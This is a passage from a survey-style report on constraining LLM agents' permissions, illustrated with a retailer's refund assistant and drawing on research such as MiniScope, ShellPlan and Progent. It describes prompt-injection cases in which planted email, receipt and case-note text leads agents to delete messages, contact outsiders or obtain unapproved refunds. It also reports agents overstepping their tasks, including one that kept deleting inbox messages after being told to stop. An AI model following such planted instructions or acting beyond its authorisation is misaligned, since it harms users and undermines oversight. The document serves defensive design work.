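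The intersection rule also prevents authority from growing as it passes to a sub-agent. Each delegation intersects the existing permissions with another role and task scope, which can remove permissions but never add them. Without this limit, an assistant that lacks the export function could obtain the customer records by asking a sub-agent that has it. Surapani and colleagues warn that authority can drift when sub-agents have their own credentials, since those credentials were not passed down the delegation chain.

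Token exchange makes this narrowing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because Jones and colleagues leave the decision to the server's policy. A request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service, so a careless request for a sub-agent can cover far more than intended. If the retailer revokes the clerk's token at the end of a shift, a new token that the harness obtained with it may continue to work unless the retailer has built a way to pass the revocation on.

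### Working out the least permissions automatically

A developer can write the refund assistant's task scope by hand. An assistant connected to someone's email, calendar and files has too many possible tasks for that. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate the permissions from the agent's plan. MiniScope sits between the agent and the user's services, holds the user's credentials, and starts each new agent with no permissions at all. It then works as follows:

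1. Before any task, MiniScope reads each service's public documentation to learn which OAuth scopes allow which methods (individual operations, such as deleting a message).
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If scope A's methods are a subset of scope B's, A goes below B.
3. The agent receives a request and submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that allows every call in the plan.
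5. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. The user can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse.
6. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes, and attaches the user's real credentials only if the call passes.

The solver chooses a value x(v) for each scope v, 1 to include it and 0 to leave it out. It then minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v),

subject to the condition that at least one included scope allows each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. This takes some calculation because many methods belong to several scopes. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 methods do, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the cheapest set.

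Counting methods is a crude way to measure power, since deleting a mailbox and listing its labels both count as one. Methods that two scopes share are also counted twice. Two scopes with four methods each, two of them shared, allow six different methods but count as eight. A broader scope with seven methods, including those six, counts as seven, so the solver would choose it. Zhu and colleagues allow other measures and treat the choice of measure as a separate problem.

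They compared the solver with language models that received the same plan and list of scopes, plus an instruction to apply least privilege. The requests were synthetic and covered ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. The solver's answers were the standard, so the solver was correct by definition. Three commercial models matched its answer on 70–83% of requests, and two open models on 20–34%. The models' errors were often small. On tasks within a single application, GPT-5's choices allowed 3–4% more methods than the solver's on average, but Qwen3-30B's allowed 28–37% more.

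The solver also found excess permissions in six connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allow 50 methods when its tools needed 32. The extra methods included changing and deleting emails, although the interface described the connector as read-only. Claude's connector for Google's file storage requested scopes that allow 45 methods when its tools needed 27.

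MiniScope added 1–6% to the time an agent took. On tasks across several applications, the agent needed about 5 seconds with MiniScope and about 20 when GPT-5 chose the permissions. These times exclude the time users take to answer prompts, which is probably the largest delay. Taking five seconds to answer one prompt would double the length of a five-second task. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

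MiniScope's main weakness is that the agent writes the plan. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete it. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly works out the minimum permissions for the new plan, which now include deleting messages. The user has to notice that the permission request goes too far. MiniScope also doesn't try to stop attacks that stay within an approved scope. If the user has approved refunds, it would allow a refund on order 4471 instead of 4417.

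### Authority that outlives its use

An agent that starts a task with the right permissions can have more than it needs by the end. Suppose the assistant looks up order 4417, issues the refund and then emails the customer. It no longer needs permission to issue refunds while it writes the email. If it keeps that permission, an instruction planted in the customer's next reply could lead it to request another refund.

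Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this. At each step t, they compare the permissions the agent could use, A(t), with those the step requires, P(t), and add up the excess over the whole task:

excess = Σ |A(t) \ P(t)|

At the refund desk, if the assistant has all three permissions throughout, it has two more than it needs at each of the three steps, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and keeps it, the excess is 0, then 1, then 2, for a total of 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total is 0. Yu and colleagues separately count stale permissions, which the task required earlier but won't require again. If the assistant keeps its permissions, that count is 3 whether it gets them all at once or one at a time.

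They applied four policies to 12 short workflows for storage, communication and cloud operations. The averages show the same pattern:

| Policy | Total excess | Stale part | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the domain | 117.3 | 13.0 | 22.3 |
| All of the task's permissions from the start | 26.0 | 13.0 | 5.5 |
| Each permission on first use, then kept | 13.0 | 13.0 | 5.5 |
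| Each permission for one step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions later halved the total excess but left the stale part unchanged. These results come from controlled replays of fixed scripts, with no model involved. The one-step policy scores zero by construction because it is given the exact requirements of each step, which no real system has. No workflow needs the same permission twice, so the replays can't show how often strict expiry would interrupt ordinary work.

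In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2 7B, was given a simulated email task in which a delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs with the planted instruction. The message went out in all nine runs under the three policies that keep permissions, and in none of the three runs with one-step permissions. The agent completed its required steps every time. The test covered only one model and one task, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often the problem occurs.

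MiniScope leaves stale permissions in place when a plan changes within a session, because its solver keeps everything the user has already approved and only adds to it. AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, so old permissions expire without anyone having to predict the next step. But a retailer's assistant could issue dozens of refunds in 15 minutes, so the retailer would do better to end the refund permission when the refund completes.

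Expiring permissions also work less well for reading than for acting. Once the model has read a customer's record, taking away the permission doesn't remove the record from its context. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest that, until the session ends and the context is discarded, the software keep track of the kinds of data an agent has had access to.

### How excess builds up

Ordinary cloud software shows what tends to happen when people manage permissions by hand. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 public applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. They analysed each application's source code to find the cloud operations it uses, then compared these with the permissions its developers had granted. They found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1.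 (The averages are far higher because some developers granted every operation in a service with a wildcard, and the paper gives two different figures for them.)

Most developers (88.6%) wrote one policy for the whole application, so every function received all the permissions that any function might need. In a small task manager, the function that only lists tasks could also delete them. A photo application gave all 18 of its functions seven permissions for a face-recognition service that none of its code calls. In another application, most of the permissions were for deployment tools that its functions didn't need while running.

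The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show when each permission was added or why nobody removed it. The analysis can also miss operations that go through outside libraries, and when Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested reduced permissions on some of the applications, one function broke for that reason. Still, a developer can find out which permissions these programs need by reading their code, which is fixed. An agent's needs change with each request, so its developer is more tempted to grant too many permissions.

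Microsoft describes how an agent's permissions might grow. A team gives the agent a broad read-only role for a first project, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds write access without redesigning the role. AWS warns against adding permissions whenever an agent gets an access error, without checking whether it should have had access. Both recommend regular reviews to remove unused permissions.

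### Permissions that combine across agents

A system can be unsafe even if each of its agents passes such a review. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that reads case notes and approves refunds above £50 in place of the supervisor. The second agent can't move money, and the refund assistant can write case notes and issue approved refunds but can't approve them. A customer's message then leads the refund assistant to record in the case notes that a manager has agreed to a £400 refund. The second agent reads the note and approves the refund, and the refund assistant pays it.

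The retailer granted the two sets of permissions separately, and the case notes connect them. Neither agent delegated anything to the other, so the rule that authority must shrink along a delegation chain doesn't help.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) shows how to search for such combinations before deployment. Agent U can influence agent V if U can write to something V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as two-way even when only one agent gives orders, because a reply can contain a planted instruction. He then looks for three patterns: an agent that influences another whose access it can approve, an agent that influences whoever approves its own access, and a connected group of agents that spans areas the organisation wants to keep apart. The refund example fits the second pattern.

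To keep the results manageable, the method counts an influence only if the agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. Resources form a tree, and the distance between two of them is

d = F · 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of their closest shared branch and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering share a branch at depth 1, which gives 1/8. With F at 1.75, the distance is about 0.219, exactly the threshold chosen for the example. The method therefore flags an agent in finance that writes the evidence on which an agent with access to engineering's deployment policy bases its decision.

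With the same threshold, the method could miss the two refund agents. If everything they use belongs to one unit at depth 3, the distance is at most 2/128, or about 0.016. The retailer could lower the threshold, but it would have to review more harmless pairs. Parisel reports no measurements, so it is unclear how many of the flagged combinations in a real company would be dangerous.

### Purpose and scope

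Roles also can't distinguish between two reasons for the same action. The assistant might look up order 4417 to check what the customer paid, or because a planted instruction told it to find out what the customer bought. The user, role, operation and order are the same, so a role check allows both. An attribute rule could require a stated purpose, but if the model supplies the purpose, a manipulated model can supply one that the rule accepts.

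The task's scope is supposed to capture the purpose, but someone or something has to derive it from a request in ordinary language. If a clerk types "sort out this customer's refunds", the scope might be order 4417 or every order the customer has placed. A scope that is too narrow causes false denials, and one that is too broad gives an attacker more permissions to misuse. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, language models made mistakes even when they had an exact list of planned calls, and a vague sentence is harder to interpret than such a list.

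Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a way to limit the damage from wrong estimates. An agent would start with a small baseline of permissions and could borrow more within limits its owner had set in advance. Borrowing would use up a budget that refills over time, more powerful permissions would use more of it, and the extra permissions would expire automatically. Some combinations would be forbidden however much budget remained, such as reading untrusted text and sensitive data in a session that can also send messages outside. They haven't tested the idea, and they note that an agent has no natural reason to save its budget.

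The refund desk can mostly avoid the problem because the application can set the scope from the clerk's open case, without interpreting any text. A general-purpose assistant has no such record, so the scope of its task remains an estimate.

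## Validating commands and their arguments

A permission covers many possible requests. Together, the clerk's and the assistant's permissions allow a refund of any amount up to £240 on order 4417, and the model has requested £180. Before that particular request runs, code at the enforcement point validates it by checking its form, the policy that applies to it and the current state of the order. These checks use different information and catch different errors, so it helps to keep them separate.

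### Form, policy and current state

The form check covers only the call itself. Each argument must have the right type, fall within a sensible range or come from a closed list of values. At the refund desk, the amount must be a whole number of pence above zero, because a negative refund might charge the customer. The reason must be "returned", "damaged" or "missing". This closed list also stops the model from copying a paragraph of the customer's message into a field that another agent may read later.

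The policy check determines whether the principal may perform the requested action on the object. It allows the action only if the clerk's rights, the assistant's role and the task's scope all permit it. The clerk's identity comes from the login session, not from an argument that the model fills in.

The state check determines whether the request is possible now. It reads live records to find out whether the payment exists, whether the customer has disputed it with the bank, and how much the retailer has already refunded.

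In pseudocode, with amounts in pence:

```
check_refund(clerk, assistant, case, order, amount, reason):

    # Form
    if order is not a valid order number:               return REFUSE
    if amount is not a whole number above 0:            return REFUSE
    if reason not in {returned, damaged, missing}:      return REFUSE

    # Policy
    limit = min(clerk.limit, assistant.limit, case.limit)
    if order != case.order:                             return REFUSE
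    if amount > limit:                                  return REFUSE

    # Current state
    payment = look_up(order)
    if payment is missing or disputed:                  return REFUSE
    if amount > payment.paid - payment.refunded:        return REFUSE

    if amount > 5000:                                   return ASK
    return ALLOW
```

For a £180 refund on order 4417, the three limits are £500, £500 and £240, and the retailer hasn't refunded anything yet. The request passes every check, and the code returns ASK because the amount is above £50. The £50 rule is also policy, but it runs last so that a supervisor never reviews a refund that would fail another check.

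| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| £180 on order 4417 | Ask | Valid, but above £50 |
| £45 on order 4417 | Allow | Valid, and within £50 |
| −£180 on order 4417 | Refuse | Form: negative amount |
| £600 on order 4417 | Refuse | Policy: above the limit |
| £180 on order 4471 | Refuse | Policy: not the open case |
| £180 on order 4417 again, after the first refund | Refuse | State: only £60 remains |

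The repeated request at the bottom of the table could easily happen. If the payments service pays out but its reply gets lost, the assistant may send an identical call. The form and policy checks would pass it both times. The state check catches it here only because two £180 refunds add up to more than £240. A repeated £100 refund would go through, so the retailer also needs to give each refund a unique reference and have the service pay each reference only once.

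The lookup may also fail. If the code treats a missing answer as "no problem found", an attacker or an ordinary outage can disable the state check. The safe choice is to refuse the command, although this will block some valid commands while the records are unavailable.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar division. A connector translates each tool call into a principal, an action, a resource and a set of arguments. A gate then denies, defers or permits the call, using rules that can depend on argument values and on outside facts such as the time of day. The software runs nothing if it can't load the policy or establish the agent's identity.

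Millstone and colleagues tested this in 3,621 trials with simulated versions of the workplace services Jira and ServiceNow. In the main comparison, the share of trials in which protected data leaked or a forbidden action was completed fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share they completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points. The system also removes sensitive data from what the tools return, so these figures don't isolate the effect of checking arguments.

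### Permitted and forbidden lists

The list of refund reasons names the permitted values and excludes everything else. A developer could instead list the forbidden ones, and many do this for agents that run commands on a computer. But several commands can usually produce the same effect, so a developer who wants to block that effect has to think of all of them. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found that 69.0–98.6% failed to fully block the operations they were meant to block. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average.

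Some gaps in a blocklist come from commands that its author didn't know about. Others come from programs with many uses, which authors leave off the list because people need them for everyday work. An allowlist doesn't solve this second problem, because allowing such a program also allows its harmful uses. To block only the harmful uses, the validator has to check the program's arguments as well as its name.

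Forbidden entries are still useful as exceptions to a permission. The retailer might allow refunds on any open case but forbid clerks to refund their own purchases. If someone forgets this exception, clerks can refund themselves, but the mistake doesn't let them access the customer records or do anything else the retailer hasn't permitted.

### Typed operations and command strings

The refund function is a typed operation. It has a fixed name and a few fields, each with one meaning, so validating a call mostly means comparing values. Many coding agents instead write commands as text for a shell, a program that reads a line of text and starts other programs. One line can contain several commands, variables whose values aren't yet known, patterns that stand for many files, and instructions about where to write output. A validator has to determine what the line will do before it can apply any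 policy.

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) separates interpreting a command from deciding whether to allow it. One component turns the command into a typed action, which records the operation, the files it affects, each file's zone (protected or unprotected) and the program's identity. If the component can't reliably list the effects, it reports this instead of guessing. The gate receives only the typed action and returns allow, ask or deny. It gave the expected answer in all 61 cases of a fixed test table. In a separate experiment with 65 commands, 25 had prohibited effects without the gate and none did with it. The gate blocked no harmless commands.

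Jing, an independent researcher who wrote both the gate and its tests, also checked how well the tests behind the perfect score could detect defects. He planted 50 defects in the gate, one at a time, and reran the tests. They caught 46. Three of the other four survived because no test case covered the relevant behaviour. A retailer could do the same with the refund code, for example by deleting the line that compares the order with the open case and seeing whether any test fails.

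Typed fields help only if every component interprets them the same way. Jing found that two parts of his own system assigned different roles to one field, so the same request got opposite decisions depending on its route. At the refund desk, the validator might read 18,000 as pence while the payments service reads it as pounds. The validator would approve £180 and the service would pay £18,000. A field that never reaches the validator is just as dangerous. If the refund function accepts an optional destination account and the connector leaves it out of the translation, no rule can restrict where the money goes.

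A developer has to define each typed operation in advance. A coding agent may need hundreds of programs in combinations that nobody planned, so its developers usually give it a shell.

### Running the interpretation that the validator checked

When a validator checks a command as text and then passes that text to a shell, the shell may interpret it differently and run something the validator didn't approve. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the validators of eight coding agents and found that all of them approved some commands with prohibited effects, because the validator's interpretation differed from what the shell or the programs it started did.

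Making the validator's reading more accurate would help, but the two readings could still diverge whenever someone updates either program. Li's remedy, ShellPlan, removes the second reading:

1. ShellPlan translates the text once into a typed plan. The plan lists each program to run, its arguments, any settings for it, and the files that supply its input or receive its output. ShellPlan accepts only a strict subset of the shell's language, and refers anything else to a person.
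2. It checks each program against the policy, and checks the program's options and arguments against a specification of permitted forms.
3. Some arguments get their final values only when the plan runs, such as a pattern that stands for a group of files. ShellPlan checks these arguments again once it has the values.
4. It asks the operating system to start each program directly, with the arguments as separate items. No shell reads the original text.

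The specifications in step 2 are essential because a program considered read-only may have an option that writes a file or starts another program. An earlier prototype without them allowed 32 of 55 harmful test cases of this kind, even though it parsed the commands correctly.

Li proves that ShellPlan runs only the programs in the approved plan, apart from a few fixed checks of its own. A second proof limits which files those programs can write, assuming that they behave as specified and that nobody has tampered with the computer outside the project's folder. This proof doesn't cover programs that run the project's own code. In one experiment, where the policy also allowed agents to run the project's tests, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted had effects outside the policy. All of these effects came from test runs. A sandbox is needed to limit what such code can do, and ShellPlan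 never changes the sandbox's restrictions.

Across six test suites, the ShellPlan validator admitted none of the 4,174 attack commands that produced a prohibited effect when Li ran them in an ordinary shell. Li then gave ten models both attack tasks and benign tasks. Without a validator, 62 of 90 attacks succeeded and the models completed 93 of 100 benign tasks. With ShellPlan, no attacks succeeded and the models completed 74 benign tasks. When another language model judged each command instead, six attacks succeeded and the models completed 87 benign tasks. The judge took about six seconds per task, and ShellPlan took about a thousandth of a second.

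The drop from 93 to 74 completed tasks may overstate the loss for many users. Li had written 40 of the benign tasks to demand shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and these account for 15 of the 19 lost completions. The losses also fell mainly on the four smaller models, whose total dropped from 33 to 18 out of 40. The six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks with or without ShellPlan. Across all ten models, ShellPlan stopped at least one command in 54 of the 100 benign runs, but the agents still completed 36 of those tasks, usually by rewriting the command. Nobody was available during the experiment to approve the commands that ShellPlan referred, so they all failed. A real deployment would probably complete more tasks, but someone would have to answer the approval requests.

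How many commands ShellPlan admits depends heavily on the agent's habits. In recordings of real agents, it admitted 75.2% of the read-only steps in one collection and none of the 108 in another, where the agent started every command by changing folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li suggests adding support for this, but every addition to the accepted language is more code to get right. Audits of two earlier versions found 33 faults, 14 of which affected security. The version used in the experiments can still allow writes to a project's protected settings in one known edge case. As with Jing's gate, the same person built the tool and most of its tests.

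### Progent's rules and its solver

Once a request is in typed form, the quality of the check depends on the rules, and a general-purpose assistant needs different rules for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes new rules as the agent works and limits how far they can grow. The details here come from the May 2026 version.

A Progent rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and sets conditions on its arguments. Simplified rules for order 4417 could look like this:

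```
forbid  refund    when  amount > 240
allow   refund    when  order == 4417
allow   look_up   when  order == 4417
```

When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks that tool's forbid rules first and blocks the call if the conditions of any of them hold. Otherwise, it allows the call only if the conditions of an allow rule hold. The check doesn't use a model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. Each rule can also specify whether Progent responds to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error message.

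By default, the message includes the reason for the block and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. Millstone and colleagues instead return only a failure, so the agent learns nothing about the policy. An explanation helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but a manipulated agent can use it to look for a request that will pass.

In Progent, a model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has read any outside text. After a tool call, the model may propose new rules based on what the tool returned. The returned text could contain planted instructions, so before showing it to the model, Progent asks the model whether the rules might need to change. Progent then checks any proposed change with a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions.

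Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ allows and P doesn't. If it finds none, the new rules take effect automatically. If it finds any, the change needs approval. Lowering the refund limit from £240 to £180 is a narrowing. Raising it to £300 is an expansion, since it allows a refund of £241. Replacing order 4417 with order 4471 is also an expansion, although the new policy allows no more calls than the old one, because it allows different calls.

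Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a messaging service, so the agent needs permission to read emails and post messages. Somebody has to approve this expansion. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name, and Progent applies the narrowing automatically. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to add permission to send email, the change is an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

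When GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attack tasks that steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent is not meant to prevent that.

These results are not strong evidence for the solver, because the experiments approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's findings never blocked anything. The improvement came from rules that a model wrote and ordinary code enforced. The first set of rules accounted for most of it, with an attack success rate of 2.5% on AgentDojo without any updates. Refusing every expansion made attacks less successful than approving them all, and no attacks succeeded with a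 careful human reviewer. Planted text that targeted the rule-writing model raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

The solver guarantees that permissions can't grow without approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text in a tool's result could lead Progent's updates to relax its limits. The solver detects such a change, but the limits are still relaxed if the approver accepts it. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo expanded permissions, so the approver has few to review. But that 6% includes both legitimate new needs and successful manipulation, and the solver can't distinguish between them.

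### Who writes the rules

In Progent, an organisation, a developer or an end user can write general rules that stay fixed, and the model writes rules for the task. Progent applies the general rules first and uses the task's rules only if the general ones neither allow nor forbid the call. A general prohibition therefore always holds, but so does a general permission, even when the task's rules are narrower. If the retailer wrote a general rule allowing refunds on any order, the task's restriction to order 4417 would have no effect.

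Millstone and colleagues avoid this by letting only the data's owner permit a call. The agent's own policy can narrow that permission but can't add to it. This matches the intersection rule, so it suits the refund desk better.

Most working products rely on rules fixed in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 11 of 14 layers in production systems used such rules, and that none generated or rewrote its policy while the agent ran. Software usually enforces developers' rules, whereas end users' rules tend to become text that the model is asked to follow. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study of the instruction files that agents load, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

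Software may enforce a rule that is wrong. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), a review, found that all the enforcement papers it covered assumed a correct policy. None studied what happens when whoever writes the policy makes a mistake, or grants too much access because narrower rules take longer to write.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, have since measured part of the problem, namely the mistakes that a model makes when it turns written rules into code. Suppose the retailer's rule is "The assigned clerk may refund orders in open cases, but never their own purchases." The mistakes they describe would affect it as follows:

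- The code drops a condition. Clerks can refund closed cases too.
- The code widens a person to a role. Any clerk can issue the refund, whoever has the case.
- The code omits the prohibition. Clerks can refund their own purchases, because the general permission covers them.

In each case the code runs without an error, and ordinary refunds work, so nobody has a reason to look at it.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave Claude 372 written rules. It produced a correct policy for 15.3% of them with a single prompt and 50.3% with a structured process. The process first extracts who may do what to which resource and under what conditions, compares these with the organisation's vocabulary, and then writes the code, tests it and returns any errors to the model. Much of the gap arises because the single prompt produced no code for 295 of the rules. On the 77 rules for which both methods produced code,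 the single prompt was correct 74.0% of the time and the structured process 90.9%.

The security failures were more frequent, but the samples are very small. Of the eight rules that needed a prohibition, the single prompt produced a working one for three and the structured process for seven. Of the five that needed a condition about ownership, the single prompt produced one for two and the structured process for all five. "Correct" also has a limited meaning here, because the process generates its tests from the same extracted parts as the code. If the model misreads "the assigned clerk" as "a clerk", the code will pass the tests even though both are wrong.

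Other systems add a critic or a solver. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) has one model draft rules from prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents while another criticises them. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered much more of the source text than earlier hand-written rules did, though a rule can cover a sentence and still misstate it. In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes rules and a solver checks them for gaps and conflicts. The rules are revised until the solver finds no more, and only then go into use. This proves that the rules satisfy certain security requirements, but someone has to state those requirements first. If nobody specifies that clerks can't refund themselves, the solver won't check for it.

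For these reasons, *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends keeping rules explicit and testing them with scenarios from someone other than the rules' author. At the refund desk, a person can write the rules. A bad test case does less harm than a bad rule, so a model could help by drafting refunds that should fail, such as one for £500.01, one on a closed case or one for the clerk's own order.

### Valid requests that serve the wrong purpose

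Suppose the retailer owes the customer £18 for a damaged part on order 4417, but the model issues a command to refund £180. The command passes all three checks because the amount is a whole number of pence, is within every limit, and is less than the £240 left to refund on the order. The payment record shows what the customer paid but not what the retailer owes, so no rule that relies only on that record can catch the mistake.

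More data would help in some cases. If the warehouse records the value of returned or damaged goods, the state check can compare the refund with that value. Each extra record lets the check test for one more kind of wrong purpose. But the warehouse has no record of whether a parcel reported missing really went missing, or whether a manager promised a refund on the phone.

Jing writes that a gate "decides nothing about the intent", only about the action. His gate also can't carry information from one command to the next, so it can miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the task's minimum permissions. For example, a web page might persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product over an equally valid one, and the purchase would still be within what the user authorised.

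An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. The July review cites a measurement in which Claude Code, a coding agent, did so in 0.0% to 17.1% of cases, depending only on the wording of the prompt. When the extra action falls within the agent's permissions, a validator will pass it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of office work in which agents often delivered what the user wanted but also did something unauthorised, so a good result doesn't show that the agent kept to its task.

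For the £180 refund, the supervisor is the first person after the clerk who could read the customer's message, look at the damaged part and notice the extra zero.

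## Which actions wait for approval, and what the approver sees

The validation code returned ASK for the £180 refund, so the request waits at an approval gate until someone other than the assistant decides. Each review takes up a supervisor's time and delays the customer, so the retailer has to choose which requests justify one. The supervisor also needs to see enough information to recognise a bad request.

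### Refuse, allow or ask

The usual routing has three steps, which Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, set out in order. Software first refuses anything that a rule forbids, then runs anything that a rule allows, and sends whatever remains to a person. Prohibitions come first so that no convenient permission can override them. Huang and Zhou sort actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action) and impact (how much damage it does if it's wrong). The payments service's functions could sort like this:

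| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Likely harm if wrong | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the payment in the open case | No, but little to undo | The model sees one payment | Allow |
| Refund up to £50 | No | Up to £50 | Allow |
| Refund above £50, up to £500 | No | Up to £500 | Ask |
| Refund above £500 | No | More than £500 | Refuse |
| Change a payout account | Only before the next payment | Every later payment | Refuse |
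| Export customer records | No | Every customer's data | Refuse |
| Close an account | Usually | One customer loses access | Refuse |

The retailer needs to consider both reversibility and impact. It can't reverse a refund, only ask for the money back, so if it considered reversibility alone, even a £5 refund would go to the supervisor. If it considered only impact, it would treat a £300 refund like a £300 store credit, which staff can cancel until the customer spends it.

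Some of the refused actions are reasonable, such as closing an account when the customer wants it closed. But the clerk can do that directly, and an approval route would give the model access to that function again.

Even a read can be irreversible, because a password can't be made secret again once a model's provider or an attacker has seen it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, yet 61.7% would never let an agent access sensitive data.

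A threshold on single requests also lets several small refunds add up to a large one without approval. Four refunds of £45 total £180, but each is small enough to run automatically. The retailer can prevent this by comparing the £50 limit with the total refunded on the order, including the new request. The second £45 refund would then go to the supervisor.

### An approval that the assistant can't write

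For an approval gate to work, the harness must hold the call, whatever the model does. Telling the model to ask first is simpler, but it lets the model decide whether to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

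The approver's answer also has to arrive by a route that the model can't write to. If the refund function takes an argument called "approved", or the harness searches the case notes for the words "approved by supervisor", a customer's message could lead the assistant to supply the approval itself. Iyer and Babu's experiment had the same weakness when planted text could set the authorisation facts. The supervisor should sign in to a separate page, and the approval service should record the decision under that identity. The assistant's account can submit requests to this service but can't record decisions.

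Settings need the same protection, because an agent that can edit files might edit the one that controls when it must ask for approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's files can't turn off the coding agent's permission checks. If a project's settings specify a mode without these checks, the session starts in manual mode instead. This also protects a user who downloads a stranger's project that already contains such a setting.

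### Who may approve

The approver needs the authority to grant the request and shouldn't be the person who made it. The clerk who started the refund on order 4417 can't also approve it, because Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys must be held by different people. If a supervisor handles a case, a different supervisor has to approve it. A supervisor who can authorise refunds only up to £300 can't approve one for £400.

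Another agent is a poor substitute if the first agent writes what the second one reads, as with the two agents that shared case notes. When someone uses an agent to book a holiday, the same person requests the booking and approves it. This can catch the agent's mistakes, but nobody else checks the user's.

The approver also has to understand the request. Someone who can't read shell commands can approve them but can't judge whether they should run. A supervisor reviewing refunds can judge more easily, since the amount, the goods and the customer's complaint are all familiar.

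### The supervisor's screen

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, show why a description of the next step may not be enough for an approver. In their example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

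They propose four principles for the screen:

- It repeats the user's original restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact action, taken from the system's records and not from the agent's description.
- It states the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps that matter.
- It links each claim to evidence that the reviewer can open, and shows where evidence is missing.

For the £180 refund, a screen on these lines could look like this:

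```
REFUND £180.00 on order 4417
to the card that paid for it

Paid £240.00     Refunded so far £0.00     Left after this £60.00
If this is wrong, we can only ask for the money back.

Clerk's instruction   "Handle this refund."
Customer's message    "I've sent the table back. Please
                      refund the £180."               [open]
Warehouse record      Table returned, price £180.00   [open]
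Requested by          Refund assistant, for the clerk on this case
Reason for review     Refunds on this order exceed £50

[Approve £180.00]   [Change amount]   [Refuse this refund]
[Refuse, and stop refunds on this order]

If nobody answers, no money moves.
```

The model supplied the amount and the reason code, and everything else came from the clerk, the customer or the retailer's records. If the customer had reported a damaged part worth £18, that figure would appear near the model's amount on the screen, and the supervisor would have a fair chance of noticing the difference. The screen also labels the customer's words as the customer's, because a dishonest customer might write that a manager has already agreed.

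*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a colour to show how easily someone can undo the action, and a panel with the agent's reasons. Every refund would be red, so a sentence works better here than a colour. The agent's reasons can help, but a manipulated agent would use them to persuade the supervisor, so the draft leaves them out.

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person made 12 decisions (960 in total), six of them about requests that broke the user's restriction.

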